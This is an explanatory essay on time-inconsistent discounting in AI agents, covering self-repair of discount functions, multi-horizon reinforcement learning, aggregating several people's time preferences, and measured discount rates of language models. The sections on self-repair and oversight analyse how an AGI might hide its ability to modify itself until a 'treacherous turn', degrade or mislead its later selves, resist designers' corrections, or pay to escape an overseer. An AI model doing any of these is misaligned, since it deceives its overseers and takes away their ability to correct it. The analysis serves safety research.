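Most possible discount functions are inconsistent, even in the broader family that Lattimore and Hutter study, where weights may change with age. An agent that lives for ten steps has 55 weights in its discount matrix, ten at the first step, nine at the second and so on. A consistent agent can have any ten weights at the first step, but at each later step it must use the remaining weights from that first list, all multiplied by one scaling factor. That leaves 19 free numbers, so drawing all 55 weights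 at random has zero probability of producing a consistent set.

But training does not draw weights at random, so counting the possible weights does not show which preferences training will produce. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that designers often choose exponential discounting. The discount factor used in training does not fix the finished program's preferences, but it may well influence them. Miller and Yampolskiy themselves describe another pressure toward consistency: an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially. That covers only money, and learning from human behavior could push toward inconsistency.

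The count also includes departures too small to notice. The agent with β = 0.99 and δ = 0.9 in the previous section is inconsistent, but it loses less than 1 percent of what it could earn as a result. Nearly every unplanned AGI could therefore fit the description "almost certainly inconsistent" even if few of them ever changed a plan that mattered. The argument supports only the weaker claim that nobody should assume an AGI will be consistent merely because it is rational or intelligent.

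### Adding elapsed time to the delay

Suppose the AGI weights a reward t periods away by 1/(1+t) and can easily change this. Miller and Yampolskiy propose that it switch to

1/(1+t+m),

where m is the number of periods since it made the change. If it does so on Monday, m is 0 and its weights that day stay the same, so the 16 is worth 8 and the 30 is worth 10. On Tuesday m is 1:

- the 16 is immediate and worth 16 × 1/(1+0+1) = 8;
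- the 30 is one day off and worth 30 × 1/(1+1+1) = 10.

The agent still prefers to wait. Each day lowers t by one and raises m by one, so every calendar date keeps its weight. This satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency.

The same method works for any discount function D that depends only on delay, since the agent can replace D(t) with D(t+m). For a present-biased agent, the factor β then applies to every date after the day of the change, so it cancels out of all later comparisons. The agent therefore favors the present only on the day of the change and discounts exponentially afterward.

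The repair preserves the preferences the agent has at the time it makes the change. If the hyperbolic agent waits until Tuesday to repair itself, m is 0 on Tuesday, so it compares 16 with 15 and takes the 16. Consistency can also make an agent worse off. The first section described an agent whose horizon covers only today and tomorrow. It plans on Monday to take the 16, then changes its mind and gets the 30. If it repaired itself on Monday, it would permanently give Wednesday a weight of zero and take the 16.

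A repaired hyperbolic agent also grows more patient over time. A hundred days after the repair, it gives a reward another hundred days away about half the weight of an immediate one, compared with about 1 percent without the repair. Anyone relying on the agent's short-sightedness as a safety measure would gradually lose that protection, without any further change to the code.

The agent's choices also depend on when m starts counting. Miller and Yampolskiy define m as time since the modification, but later describe it as time since the AGI's creation. Both definitions make the agent consistent from then on, but only the first keeps its current preferences. Suppose a ten-day-old agent modifies itself today, when it can have 16 now or 30 tomorrow. If m counts from the modification, the agent compares 16 with 30/2 = 15 and takes the 16. If m counts from its creation, it compares 16/11 = 1.45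 with 30/12 = 2.5 and waits, contrary to its preference when it made the change.

Their formula also has a mathematical flaw. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so an agent that lives forever would put an infinite value on any steady reward and could not rank two such rewards. Hibbard's general framework avoids this by requiring the weights to have a finite sum. A steeper curve such as 1/(1+t)² meets that requirement, and the same repair works for that curve.

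### Why a capable agent would want the repair

In *The Basic AI Drives*, which many later writers on AI risk took up, Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to improve themselves and clarify their goals unless their designers take steps against it. They will also protect those goals, because a later self with different goals would work against the present ones.

A time-inconsistent AGI has a reason to change its utility function, the formula that scores outcomes, because leaving the formula alone does not preserve its preferences. The delay t counts from "now", so the same line of code ranks Tuesday and Wednesday one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday. The legal scholar Peter Salib describes a similar problem in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). An AI whose objective counts only the paper clips that it makes itself builds a more capable AI with an exact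 copy of that objective. The new AI counts only its own clips, so it becomes a rival to the first. In both cases an exact copy fails to preserve the goal, because "now" comes to refer to a different time and "itself" to a different AI.

Omohundro allowed for a few cases in which an agent would gain by changing its utility function. In one, described in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), an agent gives itself a taste for retaliation and lets others see it, which deters them from attacking. Miller and Yampolskiy extend this idea, suggesting that an AGI that would change its preferences to improve how other agents behave might also do so to improve how its later selves behave.

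Omohundro also expected a self-improving system to remove any irrationality that could make it lose resources for nothing, even before anyone exploited it, as long as the fix took few resources. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so travels in circles. A naive hyperbolic agent can lose resources in a similar way. Suppose it holds a claim to the 16 on Monday. A trader offers to exchange this for a claim to the 30 for a fee of 1.5, and the agent accepts because the exchange is worth 2 to it. On Tuesday the trader offers to reverse the exchange for 0.5, and the agent accepts again because 16 now beats 15 by 1. It ends up with the 16 it started with, having paid 2 in fees.

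A sophisticated agent would foresee the second trade and refuse the first. It would still want the repair, because it could not get the 30 otherwise. The dispute over whether inconsistency is irrational therefore matters less than it seems, because Monday's self has a motive to control what Tuesday's self does even if each self is rational by the economists' definition.

Formal work on self-modification supports this view, although it leaves out the inconsistent case. Hibbard proved that an agent that can choose its own future policy will change neither its utility function nor its discounting, provided that it modifies itself only for a strict gain. For the proof he replaced his general discount function with a constant factor γ. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, kept the constant factor, dropped the requirement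 of a strict gain and compared three designs:

| Design | How it judges the future | What it expects its later self to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | Follow its present policy | Gives itself a utility function that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function | Follow its present policy | Is indifferent to changing itself, and may do damage |
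| Realistic | By its present utility function | Follow whatever policy it has installed | Makes only harmless changes |

Their example is a chess program that finds a bug that lets it permanently set its own utility to the maximum. The hedonistic program uses the bug, but the realistic one does not, because using it would leave its later self with no reason to win at chess.

By the same reasoning, a realistic agent that discounts hyperbolically should make the repair, though this is an inference, since Everitt and colleagues prove nothing about such agents. On Monday the agent chooses the policy it will follow on Tuesday. It judges by Monday's weights, so it installs a policy of waiting. An ignorant agent resembles a naive one and would see no need for the repair.

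Miller and Yampolskiy argue that a rational AGI could not, by definition, find its future preferences acceptable if they conflicted with its present ones, because if it did, it would already have them. This is true only of an agent that judges the future by its present utility function. An agent with the hedonistic design does not, and Everitt and colleagues warn that systems built on reinforcement learning may not either.

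Repairing its own discounting could also make an agent harder to correct. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to change its utility function, even if they specified it wrongly. A repaired agent would presumably defend its new discount weights in the same way.

### Six reasons to leave the inconsistency in place

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AGI might not repair itself, at least at first.

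The AGI may be unable to rewrite its discounting. Its creators may have blocked changes to its utility function because they believed it matched human needs, and the block would then preserve the inconsistency too. Omohundro doubted that such barriers would hold against a capable system. A system that could not edit its source code might build other agents to do the work, or run a second layer of software on top of the first and edit that. How hard it tries should depend on how much it stands to gain. The gain is only 2 for a single choice between 16 and 30, but an AGI may expect to face many such choices. A designer who plans to lock a utility function therefore has good reason to check its discounting first.

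The AGI may also be unwilling to make the change, either because it dislikes changing its preferences or because it would have to give up something else it values. Miller and Yampolskiy compare this to a person who most wants to marry someone extremely charitable but dislikes coming second to strangers. The person could remove the dislike, but only by becoming someone who doesn't mind neglect. An AI might also hold back because, as Salib argues, it cannot be sure that a changed version of itself will keep its goals. He expects AIs of roughly human ability to see this danger before they can solve it, and so to hold off improving themselves. But he is writing about gains in capability, and adding m to a formula is a far smaller change that an agent could check on paper. His worry applies more strongly to a neural network that has learned to discount without anyone writing a formula, because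 there may be no single line to edit.

The third reason is that the AGI may be able to bind its later self without changing its preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that, besides using ordinary commitment devices, it could reduce its later self's intelligence and resources, or corrupt the information that self receives. The later self would know what the earlier one wanted, that their preferences mostly agree, and that the earlier self could make better decisions, so it might follow the old plan to avoid a serious mistake.

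In the example, a little doubt would be enough to make Tuesday's weakened self wait. Suppose it is certain that the old plan will bring the 30, but sees a one-in-ten chance that it has misread the other offer and would get nothing. Taking the 16 is then worth 14.4 on average, while waiting is worth 15. The method fails if the later self will face too many kinds of situation for the earlier self to leave instructions for each. A less intelligent self may also make bad decisions of its own. The people running the system might mistake such self-binding for an ordinary fault.

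The fourth reason concerns human control. Miller and Yampolskiy draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to win. An AGI whose intelligence grew gradually might hide its ability to modify itself and leave its preferences inconsistent, even if it could fix them quickly, because the fix would warn people that it could depart from the purposes they had given it. If so, overseers cannot conclude from a persistent inconsistency that the system is unable to remove it.

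But an inconsistent agent would find it hard to carry out such a plan. It would have to keep up the pretense for a long time, with frequent chances to gain something immediately by dropping it, and its preferences might reverse at any of them, as they do on Tuesday. An agent that foresaw this would have reason to repair or bind itself before it began to wait. The fourth reason is therefore most plausible for an AGI whose inconsistency is mild or that has few chances to gain by acting early.

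The fifth reason is that the repair takes time the agent could use for something more urgent. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI racing to capture resources across an expanding universe, where every nanosecond of delay puts some of them out of reach forever. This would explain postponing the repair only briefly. Ordinary procrastination may matter more, because a present-biased agent tends to put off tasks that, like this repair, take effort now and bring benefits later. An agent that underestimated its bias could keep planning to repair itself tomorrow.

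The last reason is time dilation. In Einstein's theory of relativity, clocks run at different rates depending on their speed and on gravity, so the AGI has no single correct value of m. A later self could change its own m by traveling close to the speed of light or near a black hole.

### The overseer as a commitment device

Instead of repairing itself, Monday's agent could rely on someone else to make it wait. Miller and Yampolskiy do not apply their example to human oversight, but we can infer some consequences from its numbers.

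Suppose an overseer will block the agent from taking the 16 on Tuesday. On Monday, a sophisticated agent welcomes this and would give up as much as 2 for it, as it would for a binding contract. On Tuesday, it values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at only 15, so it would give up as much as 1 to get rid of the same overseer. Its consent on Monday was sincere, but its preferences have since changed.

Consent given early is therefore weak evidence of later compliance. Several kinds of agent would accept the overseer on Monday, and some of them would resist on Tuesday:

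| Agent | On Monday | On Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | Accepts, but would pay nothing | Waits anyway |
| Exponential, δ = 0.4 | Objects | Resists |
| Hyperbolic, naive | Accepts, but would pay nothing | Resists |
| Hyperbolic, sophisticated | Welcomes the overseer and would pay up to 2 | Resists and would pay up to 1 to escape |
| Hyperbolic, repaired on Monday | Accepts, but would pay nothing | Waits anyway |

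An agent's eagerness for oversight may even be a warning sign. In this example, the only agent that would give something up to have the overseer is the one that expects to misbehave without it. Early objections can also mislead. If the overseer instead wanted the agent to take the 16, the hyperbolic agent would object on Monday but cooperate on Tuesday.

A better test would put the question to the agent when the smaller reward is immediately available. An overseer could also use the agent's cooperation on Monday to set up controls that do not depend on its cooperation on Tuesday. If the control is an immediate penalty, just over 1 is enough to deter the agent on Tuesday. A penalty imposed t days later must exceed 1 + t, so one imposed after 30 days would have to exceed 31, about twice the reward at stake.

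Some agents whose preferences reverse would still not want an overseer on Monday. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, model an agent that is perfectly patient but sees the future unclearly. Its estimates of distant rewards are noisy, so it sensibly shifts them toward the average value of such rewards. If that average is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, the agent's average estimate of a reward is the true value multiplied by 1/(1+αt). The constant α is the variance of the noise at a delay of one period divided by the variance of the rewards.

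With α = 1, this agent's average estimates of the 16 and the 30 equal the hyperbolic agent's valuations on both days. But it doesn't regard Tuesday's choice as a lapse, because it will have better information on Tuesday. It therefore has no wish to bind itself and would have no reason to adopt the repair. If an overseer knows that the later reward is worth 30 and tells the agent, the agent will wait, provided it believes the overseer. The hyperbolic agent already knows what the later reward is worth but still takes the 16 on Tuesday.

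## A learning agent built from many discount rates

An average of many exponential discount curves can be exactly hyperbolic. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to build a hyperbolic agent with ordinary reinforcement learning. The usual shortcut, which adds today's reward to γ times tomorrow's value, works only for exponential discounting, so the agent applies it many times in parallel, each time with a different γ, and averages the results.

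### The identity

The average is

1/(1+kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ)·γᵗ dγ, where w(γ) = (1/k)·γ^(1/k − 1)

and w(γ) is the weight on each discount factor γ. To prove it, combine the two powers of γ, which turns the right-hand side into

(1/k) ∫₀¹ γ^(1/k + t − 1) dγ.

The integral of γ^(a−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/a for any positive a. Here a = 1/k + t, so with the constant factor 1/k the result is (1/k)/(1/k + t), and multiplying top and bottom by k gives 1/(1+kt). At t = 0 this equals 1, so the weights sum to 1 and the integral is a weighted average.

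With k = 1, every factor between 0 and 1 gets equal weight. The average of γ is then 1/2, the average of γ² is 1/3 and the average of γ³ is 1/4, which are the values hyperbolic discounting gives at delays of 1, 2 and 3. A smaller k shifts the weight toward factors closer to 1. With k = 0.05, half the weight is on factors above 0.966.

The value of a plan is a weighted sum of its rewards, so the same averaging works for whole plans. No program can learn infinitely many values, so Fedus and colleagues approximate the integral with a limited set of discount factors. Their listed settings for Atari video games use ten factors, the highest of which is 0.99. One neural network converts the screen into an internal description, and a small output layer for each factor estimates the value of every action. Because of the cap at 0.99, the agent discounts almost exponentially at long delays. A reward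 500 steps away can weigh no more than 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7 percent, while a true hyperbolic curve with k = 0.01 would give it 17 percent.

The averaging is exact only if all the estimates are based on the same later behavior. The formula meets this condition, but Fedus and colleagues describe the estimates as coming from Q-learning, a standard method that values an action as if the agent will act as well as possible afterward, and the best later behavior depends on γ. In the choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, with k = 1, the estimates with γ above 0.53 are then based on taking the 30, and the others on taking the 16. Their average on Monday is about 10.8, although the 30 is worth only 10 to the agent and the 16 only 8. An agent built this way would overvalue keeping its options open.

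### Where the gain in Atari came from

Fedus and colleagues added their method to Rainbow, then a strong program for playing Atari games. The hyperbolic version scored higher than Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games. It both chose its actions hyperbolically and learned values for many discount factors, so the researchers tested which change mattered by building a version that learned all the values but acted on a single fixed factor. This version performed about as well as the hyperbolic one, with no significant difference. The gain therefore seems to have come from learning values over several horizons as a side task, which gives a network more to learn from than the rewards alone.

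They then ran the version with the side task on 60 games. In their table of scores, it did better than Rainbow on 39, worse on 18 and the same on 3. The score rose from about 11,800 to 65,000 on Seaquest and fell from about 21,600 to 900 on Private Eye, but with only three runs per game, results on single games mean little. The side task also worked poorly with Rainbow's method of replaying some past experiences more often than others.

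Hyperbolic choice may still be useful despite these results. Fedus and colleagues expected it to help only when an agent faces an unknown risk and must choose between small early rewards and large late ones, and Atari games involve little risk of that kind. But the results gave designers no reason to make an agent hyperbolic just to improve its scores. In addition, Lesmana and Pun warn that any modification of a time-consistent objective may make it inconsistent. The version of the agent that acts on a single discount factor avoids this problem.

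*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) keeps the many horizons but drops the hyperbolic curve. Its program learns how much to rely on each discount factor in each situation. The paper cites neuroscience from 2024 and 2025 suggesting that different dopamine neurons track value over different timescales. The program used ten factors on three small grid-world tasks in turn, with 4,000 episodes on each. It scored between 36 and 40 points in every run, about as well as the best single factor for each task. On the third task, however, five of the runs gave most weight to factors that work poorly on their own. The program stored its values in a table instead of a neural network, and Samiei and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods of adjusting γ.

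All of this program's estimates are based on the behavior the agent actually follows, which avoids the overvaluation in the Monday example. The program learns its weights by trying to predict total undiscounted reward, so its many discount factors help it learn and don't reflect a preference for earlier rewards.

### An unknown risk of losing the reward

The case for a hyperbolic agent rests mainly on risk. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, starts from an agent that discounts only because it might never receive the reward. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, gives the example of a delayed reward with a 60 percent chance of arriving, which the agent should value at 60 percent of the same reward now.

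If a reward faces a constant, known risk of being lost (the hazard rate, λ), it survives t periods with probability e^(−λt), so the agent discounts exponentially with γ = e^(−λ). An agent that doesn't know λ should average the survival probability over the values λ might have. Sozou considers an agent whose belief about λ has the density (1/k)·e^(−λ/k), which has mean k and makes low risks more likely than high ones. Replacing e^(−λ) with γ turns the average survival probability into the identity above, so the agent's discount function is 1/(1+kt). The curve flattens because a reward that has lasted a long time was probably at low risk, so waiting one more period adds little danger.

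Fedus and colleagues tested this in a simple environment they call Pathworld. The agent chooses one path and follows it until it reaches the end or dies. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. Each round, the environment draws a new hazard rate from Sozou's distribution with k = 0.05, and the agent cannot see it. Path i is therefore worth i/(1 + 0.05i²). Paths 4 and 5 tie for best at 2.22, and path 10 is worth 1.67.

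The hyperbolic agent's estimates were almost exact, with an average squared error of 0.002, against 0.566 for the best exponential agent, which used a single discount factor. An agent with γ = 0.975 also picked a best path, but it misjudged paths it didn't take. For example, it would value path 10 at only 0.80. The hyperbolic agent's advantage also depended on knowing the risk distribution. When it assumed half the true k, its error was 0.814, worse than the best exponential agent's. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution with the same average, the errors were 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for the best exponential one.

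Pathworld involves only one decision, so the agent cannot reverse itself. If it could choose again later, it would have new evidence, because a reward that has survived is less likely to be at high risk. By Bayes' rule, after m periods of survival the agent should multiply its belief in each λ by e^(−λm) and renormalize. The new belief has the same shape, but its average is k/(1+km) instead of k.

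With k = 1, the agent plans on Monday to wait for the 30. If both rewards are still available on Tuesday, its average estimate of the risk falls from 1 to 1/2. The 30 is then worth 30/(1 + 1/2) = 20, which is more than 16, so the agent waits as planned. After m periods, its weights are proportional to 1/(1+t+m), the formula that Miller and Yampolskiy proposed as a repair. The agent doesn't need this repair because updating its beliefs on the evidence already makes it more patient.

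An agent that forgot on Tuesday that the rewards had survived Monday would value the 30 at 15 and take the 16. Ignoring Monday's survival would make sense if a new risk were drawn every day, but then the chance of surviving each day would be 1/2 whatever had happened before, and the agent should discount exponentially. On Monday it would value the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 7.5, so it would want the 16 on both days. The reversal is therefore unjustified whether the risk lasts or is redrawn daily. As described, Fedus and colleagues' agent uses the same fixed weights at every step, so in a longer task it could reverse its choice where an agent that updated on survival would not.

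Fedus and colleagues imagine a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow, and many people take the money today. If the offer is instead $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366, many choose to wait the extra day. People who suspect that the stranger might break the promise can make both choices without being time-inconsistent. To find out whether they are, someone would have to ask them again after a year. However, uncertainty about when a reward will arrive can produce preference reversals, as in a model by Dasgupta and Maskin that Fedus and colleagues cite.

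### A designer who does not know the right rate

A designer may be unsure how much an agent should discount, which is a different problem from being unsure how biased an existing agent is. Suppose the right rate is either 1 or 10 percent a year, with even odds, so that each further year multiplies the weight by either 0.99 or 0.90. The designer averages the two weights for each year:

| Years from now | Weight at 1% | Weight at 10% | Average weight | Effective rate over the next year |
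|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.349 | 0.627 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 0.818 | 0.122 | 0.470 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.005 | 0.305 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.00003 | 0.183 | 1.0% |

The effective rate starts at 5.5 percent, the midpoint of the 1 and 10 percent rates, and falls to about 1.1 percent after fifty years. By then the 10 percent rate contributes almost nothing to the average weight, so that average falls at close to 1 percent a year. Averaging the rates instead of the weights would give a constant 5.5 percent rate and a weight of 0.059 after fifty years, about a fifth of what averaging the weights gives.

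Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, applied this reasoning to public projects. He surveyed 2,160 economists and found that their opinions on the discount rate differed so widely that society's effective rate should decline significantly over time, even if each economist believed in a constant rate.

The method of averaging matters a lot when the rates are uncertain returns on investment. After fifty years, one unit invested today would grow to 1/0.605 = 1.65 at the low rate or 1/0.005 = 194 at the high one. The average is about 98, which suggests that a unit fifty years from now is worth only about 0.01 today, instead of the 0.305 found by averaging the discount factors. With this method, the effective rate rises toward 10 percent. Economists call this conflict the Weitzman-Gollier puzzle. According to *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*,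 the two methods agree once people plan their consumption optimally and the probabilities are adjusted for risk, and the long-run rate then declines toward its lowest possible value. The puzzle doesn't affect Sozou's argument, because the average weight there is the chance that the reward survives.

A declining discount rate can cause preference reversals. Suppose the designer's software can produce a benefit of 100 in year 50 or 103 in year 51. Today it prefers the 103, because the effective rate between those years is only 1.1 percent. If it starts again from even odds in year 50, the effective rate for the next year is 5.5 percent, so the 103 is worth about 97 and the software chooses the 100.

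The software avoids this if it follows one fixed plan, in which every calendar year keeps its original average weight. Equivalently, it can each year multiply the odds on each rate by that rate's discount factor. After fifty years the odds are 0.605 to 0.005, or about 117 to 1 in favor of the low rate, so the software waits for the 103 as planned.

If the two rates represent possible risks of loss, these are also the correct odds after fifty years of survival, so the fixed plan and proper updating agree. If the rates represent two opinions about how much the future should count, the passing of fifty years is no evidence for either. A designer who still found both opinions equally plausible would have to choose between following the old plan and using even odds. But if a new argument settled the question in the meantime, acting on it would not be a time-inconsistent reversal, because the original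 plan could have specified what to do in that case.

### Serving people with different patience

The same arithmetic applies if the two rates belong to two people whom the agent serves. Giving the agent a discount factor halfway between theirs can lead it to choose an option that both people reject, as an example from Samiei and colleagues shows. One option gives 10 immediately. The other gives nothing now, then 50, and then a loss of 50. A person with γ = 0.1 values the second option at 4.5 because the 50 comes too late. A person with γ = 0.9 also values it at 4.5 because the later loss cancels most of the gain. Both prefer the 10, but an agent with γ = 0.5 values the second option at 12.5 and chooses it.

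Adding up the two people's values avoids this, but it makes the agent present-biased. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove a more general result about people who must share one stream of consumption. If these people differ at all in patience, every way of combining their preferences is time-inconsistent, lets one person decide everything, or sometimes passes over an option that would make someone better off and nobody worse off. In their laboratory experiments, about three quarters of the people who chose on behalf of a group showed a present bias, and less than 2 percent were time-consistent. In their *Collective Time Preferences*, the problem arises even when everyone enjoys consumption in the same way. They conclude that a single decision maker with several "personalities" must also be time-inconsistent.

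Millner and Heal object in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that this result depends on a further assumption. A later version of the paper distinguishes time consistency from time invariance, which requires preferences to look the same from every date. An agent that adds up its users' values with equal weights every morning is time-invariant, while one that keeps the weights from its first morning's plan is time-consistent. Millner and Heal show that a group's preferences can be time-consistent if they don't have to be time-invariant. We can't tell from the choices people make for themselves which property a group should have, because a person with a constant discount rate has both.

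Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, brings the problem to AI systems that serve several people or goals. In his example, an agent can either play or work at each step. Playing earns 0.5, which it discounts with a factor of 0.5, and working earns 0.3, which it discounts with a factor of 0.9. It adds up the two values:

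| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it sees the same four values and plays again, so it ends up following the worst of the four plans. Each goal is consistent on its own, and the procrastination comes from adding them together.

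Pitis proves that no fixed way of weighting the goals can solve this in general. Suppose two goals have weights w₁ and w₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Today the agent weights tomorrow's values by w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂, but tomorrow it will weight them by w₁ and w₂. For the agent to keep its plans, the two pairs must be proportional, which is possible only if γ₁ = γ₂. The proof assumes that every goal has some weight, that the combined agent maximizes expected value, and that it is indifferent between two options whenever all the goals are.

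He solves this by multiplying each goal's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After one step, the weights on play and work are 0.5 and 0.9. Playing again before starting work is now worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, while starting work immediately is worth 2.70, so the agent works as planned. The reward for playing has fallen although the situation looks the same as before. In that sense the reward depends on history, so the program must store one extra number for each goal. If the discount factors are constant, it can store just the number of steps taken so far.

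This gives the first plan control over everything that follows. Suppose a household robot starts by weighting Alice and Bob equally, with yearly discount factors of 0.99 for Alice and 0.90 for Bob. Fifty years later, Bob has less than 1 percent of the total weight, even though he cares as much as Alice does about what happens that day. Pitis argues that people shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences. He proposes "historical discounting", in which the agent at each step keeps a share η of its inherited weights and takes the rest from current preferences.

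He tests this on a version of the example in which the agent's taste for constant play gives way over ten steps to a taste for playing once every ten steps:

| η | What the agent does | Value by its first preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.105 |
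| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.98, the agent loses almost nothing as judged by its initial preferences, because they give little weight to anything more than 50 steps away. Its later selves are worse off because they have to wait those 50 steps before they can play again.

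## Language models offered money now or later

Developers train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, first to continue text and then to follow requests. They don't write a discount function into the model, so researchers have to infer one from its choices, usually between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later.

### Where a model switches

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models a choice between $1000 now and a multiple of that sum in n months. The multiples ranged from 0.5 to 30 and the delays from 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's choices to find the indifference point M(n), the multiple at which the model was equally likely to choose either sum. The discount weight at that delay is 1/M(n). For example, a model that is indifferent between $1000 now and $1200 in a year has M(12) = 1.2, so it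 gives a reward a year away a weight of 0.83.

One indifference point is consistent with any kind of discounting, so the researchers needed several. In this example, the indifference point at five years would be $2488 if the model discounted exponentially, but $2000 if it discounted hyperbolically with k = 0.2 per year.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted hyperbolic and exponential curves to each model's choices and compared the average errors. The hyperbolic curve closely matched the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but the exponential curve did not. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale while the exponential fit got worse. This trend excludes models whose choices produced no consistent curve.

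The researchers conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but the shape of a discount curve does not show that. An agent that discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.2 per month gives a reward five years away a weight of 0.08, while one that discounts exponentially at 5 percent a year gives it 0.78.

A hyperbolic curve may reflect a simple-interest calculation rather than a preference. A hyperbolic agent values $1000 now the same as $1000 × (1 + kn) in n months, so the equivalent amount rises by the same number of dollars every month, as with simple interest. A model that multiplied a yearly rate by the number of years, without compounding, would look exactly hyperbolic.

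### Interest rates in advice to a user

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) had 16 models choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. For the one-year delay, the larger sum ran from $101 to $120 in $1 steps. The researchers asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half the trials. They then looked for the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices. A reliability score measures how good the match is, and equals 1 if the model always takes the $100 below some amount and always waits above it.

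A model might choose oddly because it cannot do the arithmetic. To check for this, Fish and colleagues told the models what interest rate the user wanted and tested them on the amounts nearest the cutoff. At 5 percent, compounded continuously, $100 now is worth $105.13 in a year, so a model should take the $100 over $104 or $105 in a year, but wait for $106 or $107. The 15 models that took this test chose correctly 94 to 100 percent of the time. A designer who wants a model to use a particular discount rate in single choices can apparently just state the rate.

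With no rate in the prompt, the best-fitting rates ran from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reliability ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 and tended to be higher for newer models. The rates for individual delays say more about the shape of the discounting:

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
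| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

An exponential agent would have the same rate in every column, and a hyperbolic agent's rate would fall from each column to the next. Gemini 3 Pro Preview is the only one of the 16 models whose rate falls at every step. For 12 of the models, the rate rises between one year and five years, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points.

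This result is hard to reconcile with the finding that larger models discount more hyperbolically. Both experiments included GPT-4o, and its discount rates in this one are nearly flat from six months onward. The experiments differed in their wording, the sums offered, and whether the money went to the model or to a user. The shape of the discount curve may therefore depend on the question as much as on the model.

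Nine of the 16 models had their highest discount rate at a delay of one month. Fish and colleagues suggest that these models may be allowing for a fixed cost of waiting, and they mention hyperbolic discounting as an alternative explanation. A small fixed cost raises the implied rate much more over short delays than long ones. At 5 percent a year, $100 now is worth $100.42 in a month. If a model adds $1 for having to wait, it requires $101.42, which implies an annual rate of 17 percent. Over five years, the same dollar raises the implied rate only to 5.2 percent.

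Gemini 3 Pro Preview once chose $100 now over $105 in a month. It wrote that the user might need the cash, that the payer might default, and that $5 was not worth the trouble of tracking the payment. These reasons concern risk and inconvenience rather than impatience. Assuming its four rates in the table compound continuously, a flat charge of $1.20 plus simple interest of 11 percent a year matches the delayed amounts it required to within a dollar. Fitting two numbers to four points proves little, but it shows that the pattern can be explained without giving the present any special weight.

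The researchers also varied the user's name, using 36 different names, and found no significant effect on the rates of the six models they tested. This is a weak test of robustness, because the rest of the question stayed the same.

### Small models and missed deadlines

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave language models a questionnaire that psychologists use with people, made up of 27 choices between money now and more money later. The models' discount rates were below k = 0.005, between a third and an eighth of the human figure of about 0.013. If k is measured per day, as is usual with this questionnaire, a typical person would want $139 in 30 days instead of $100 now. For the models, the figure would be between $105 and $113. This is still much more than bank interest would add, since $100 at 5 percent a year grows to about $100.41 in 30 days.

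These rates also changed when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) became more present-biased, while one with 8 billion became more patient.

The models whose choices followed no discount curve in *Sparks of Rationality*, the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, were small. The paper tested them and a few other open models with sums of $6 to $85 and delays of up to six months. The fitted choices of the 4-billion version implied less compensation for a longer wait, while those of the 8-billion version implied more, as any discounting agent's should. The models in *EconEvals* were mostly much larger, which may be why their choices were more orderly.

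Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models respect a deadline, which is separate from patience. They offered 30 models a choice between an investment that paid $20,000 in six months and one that paid $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. When the investor needed the money within one to five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time.

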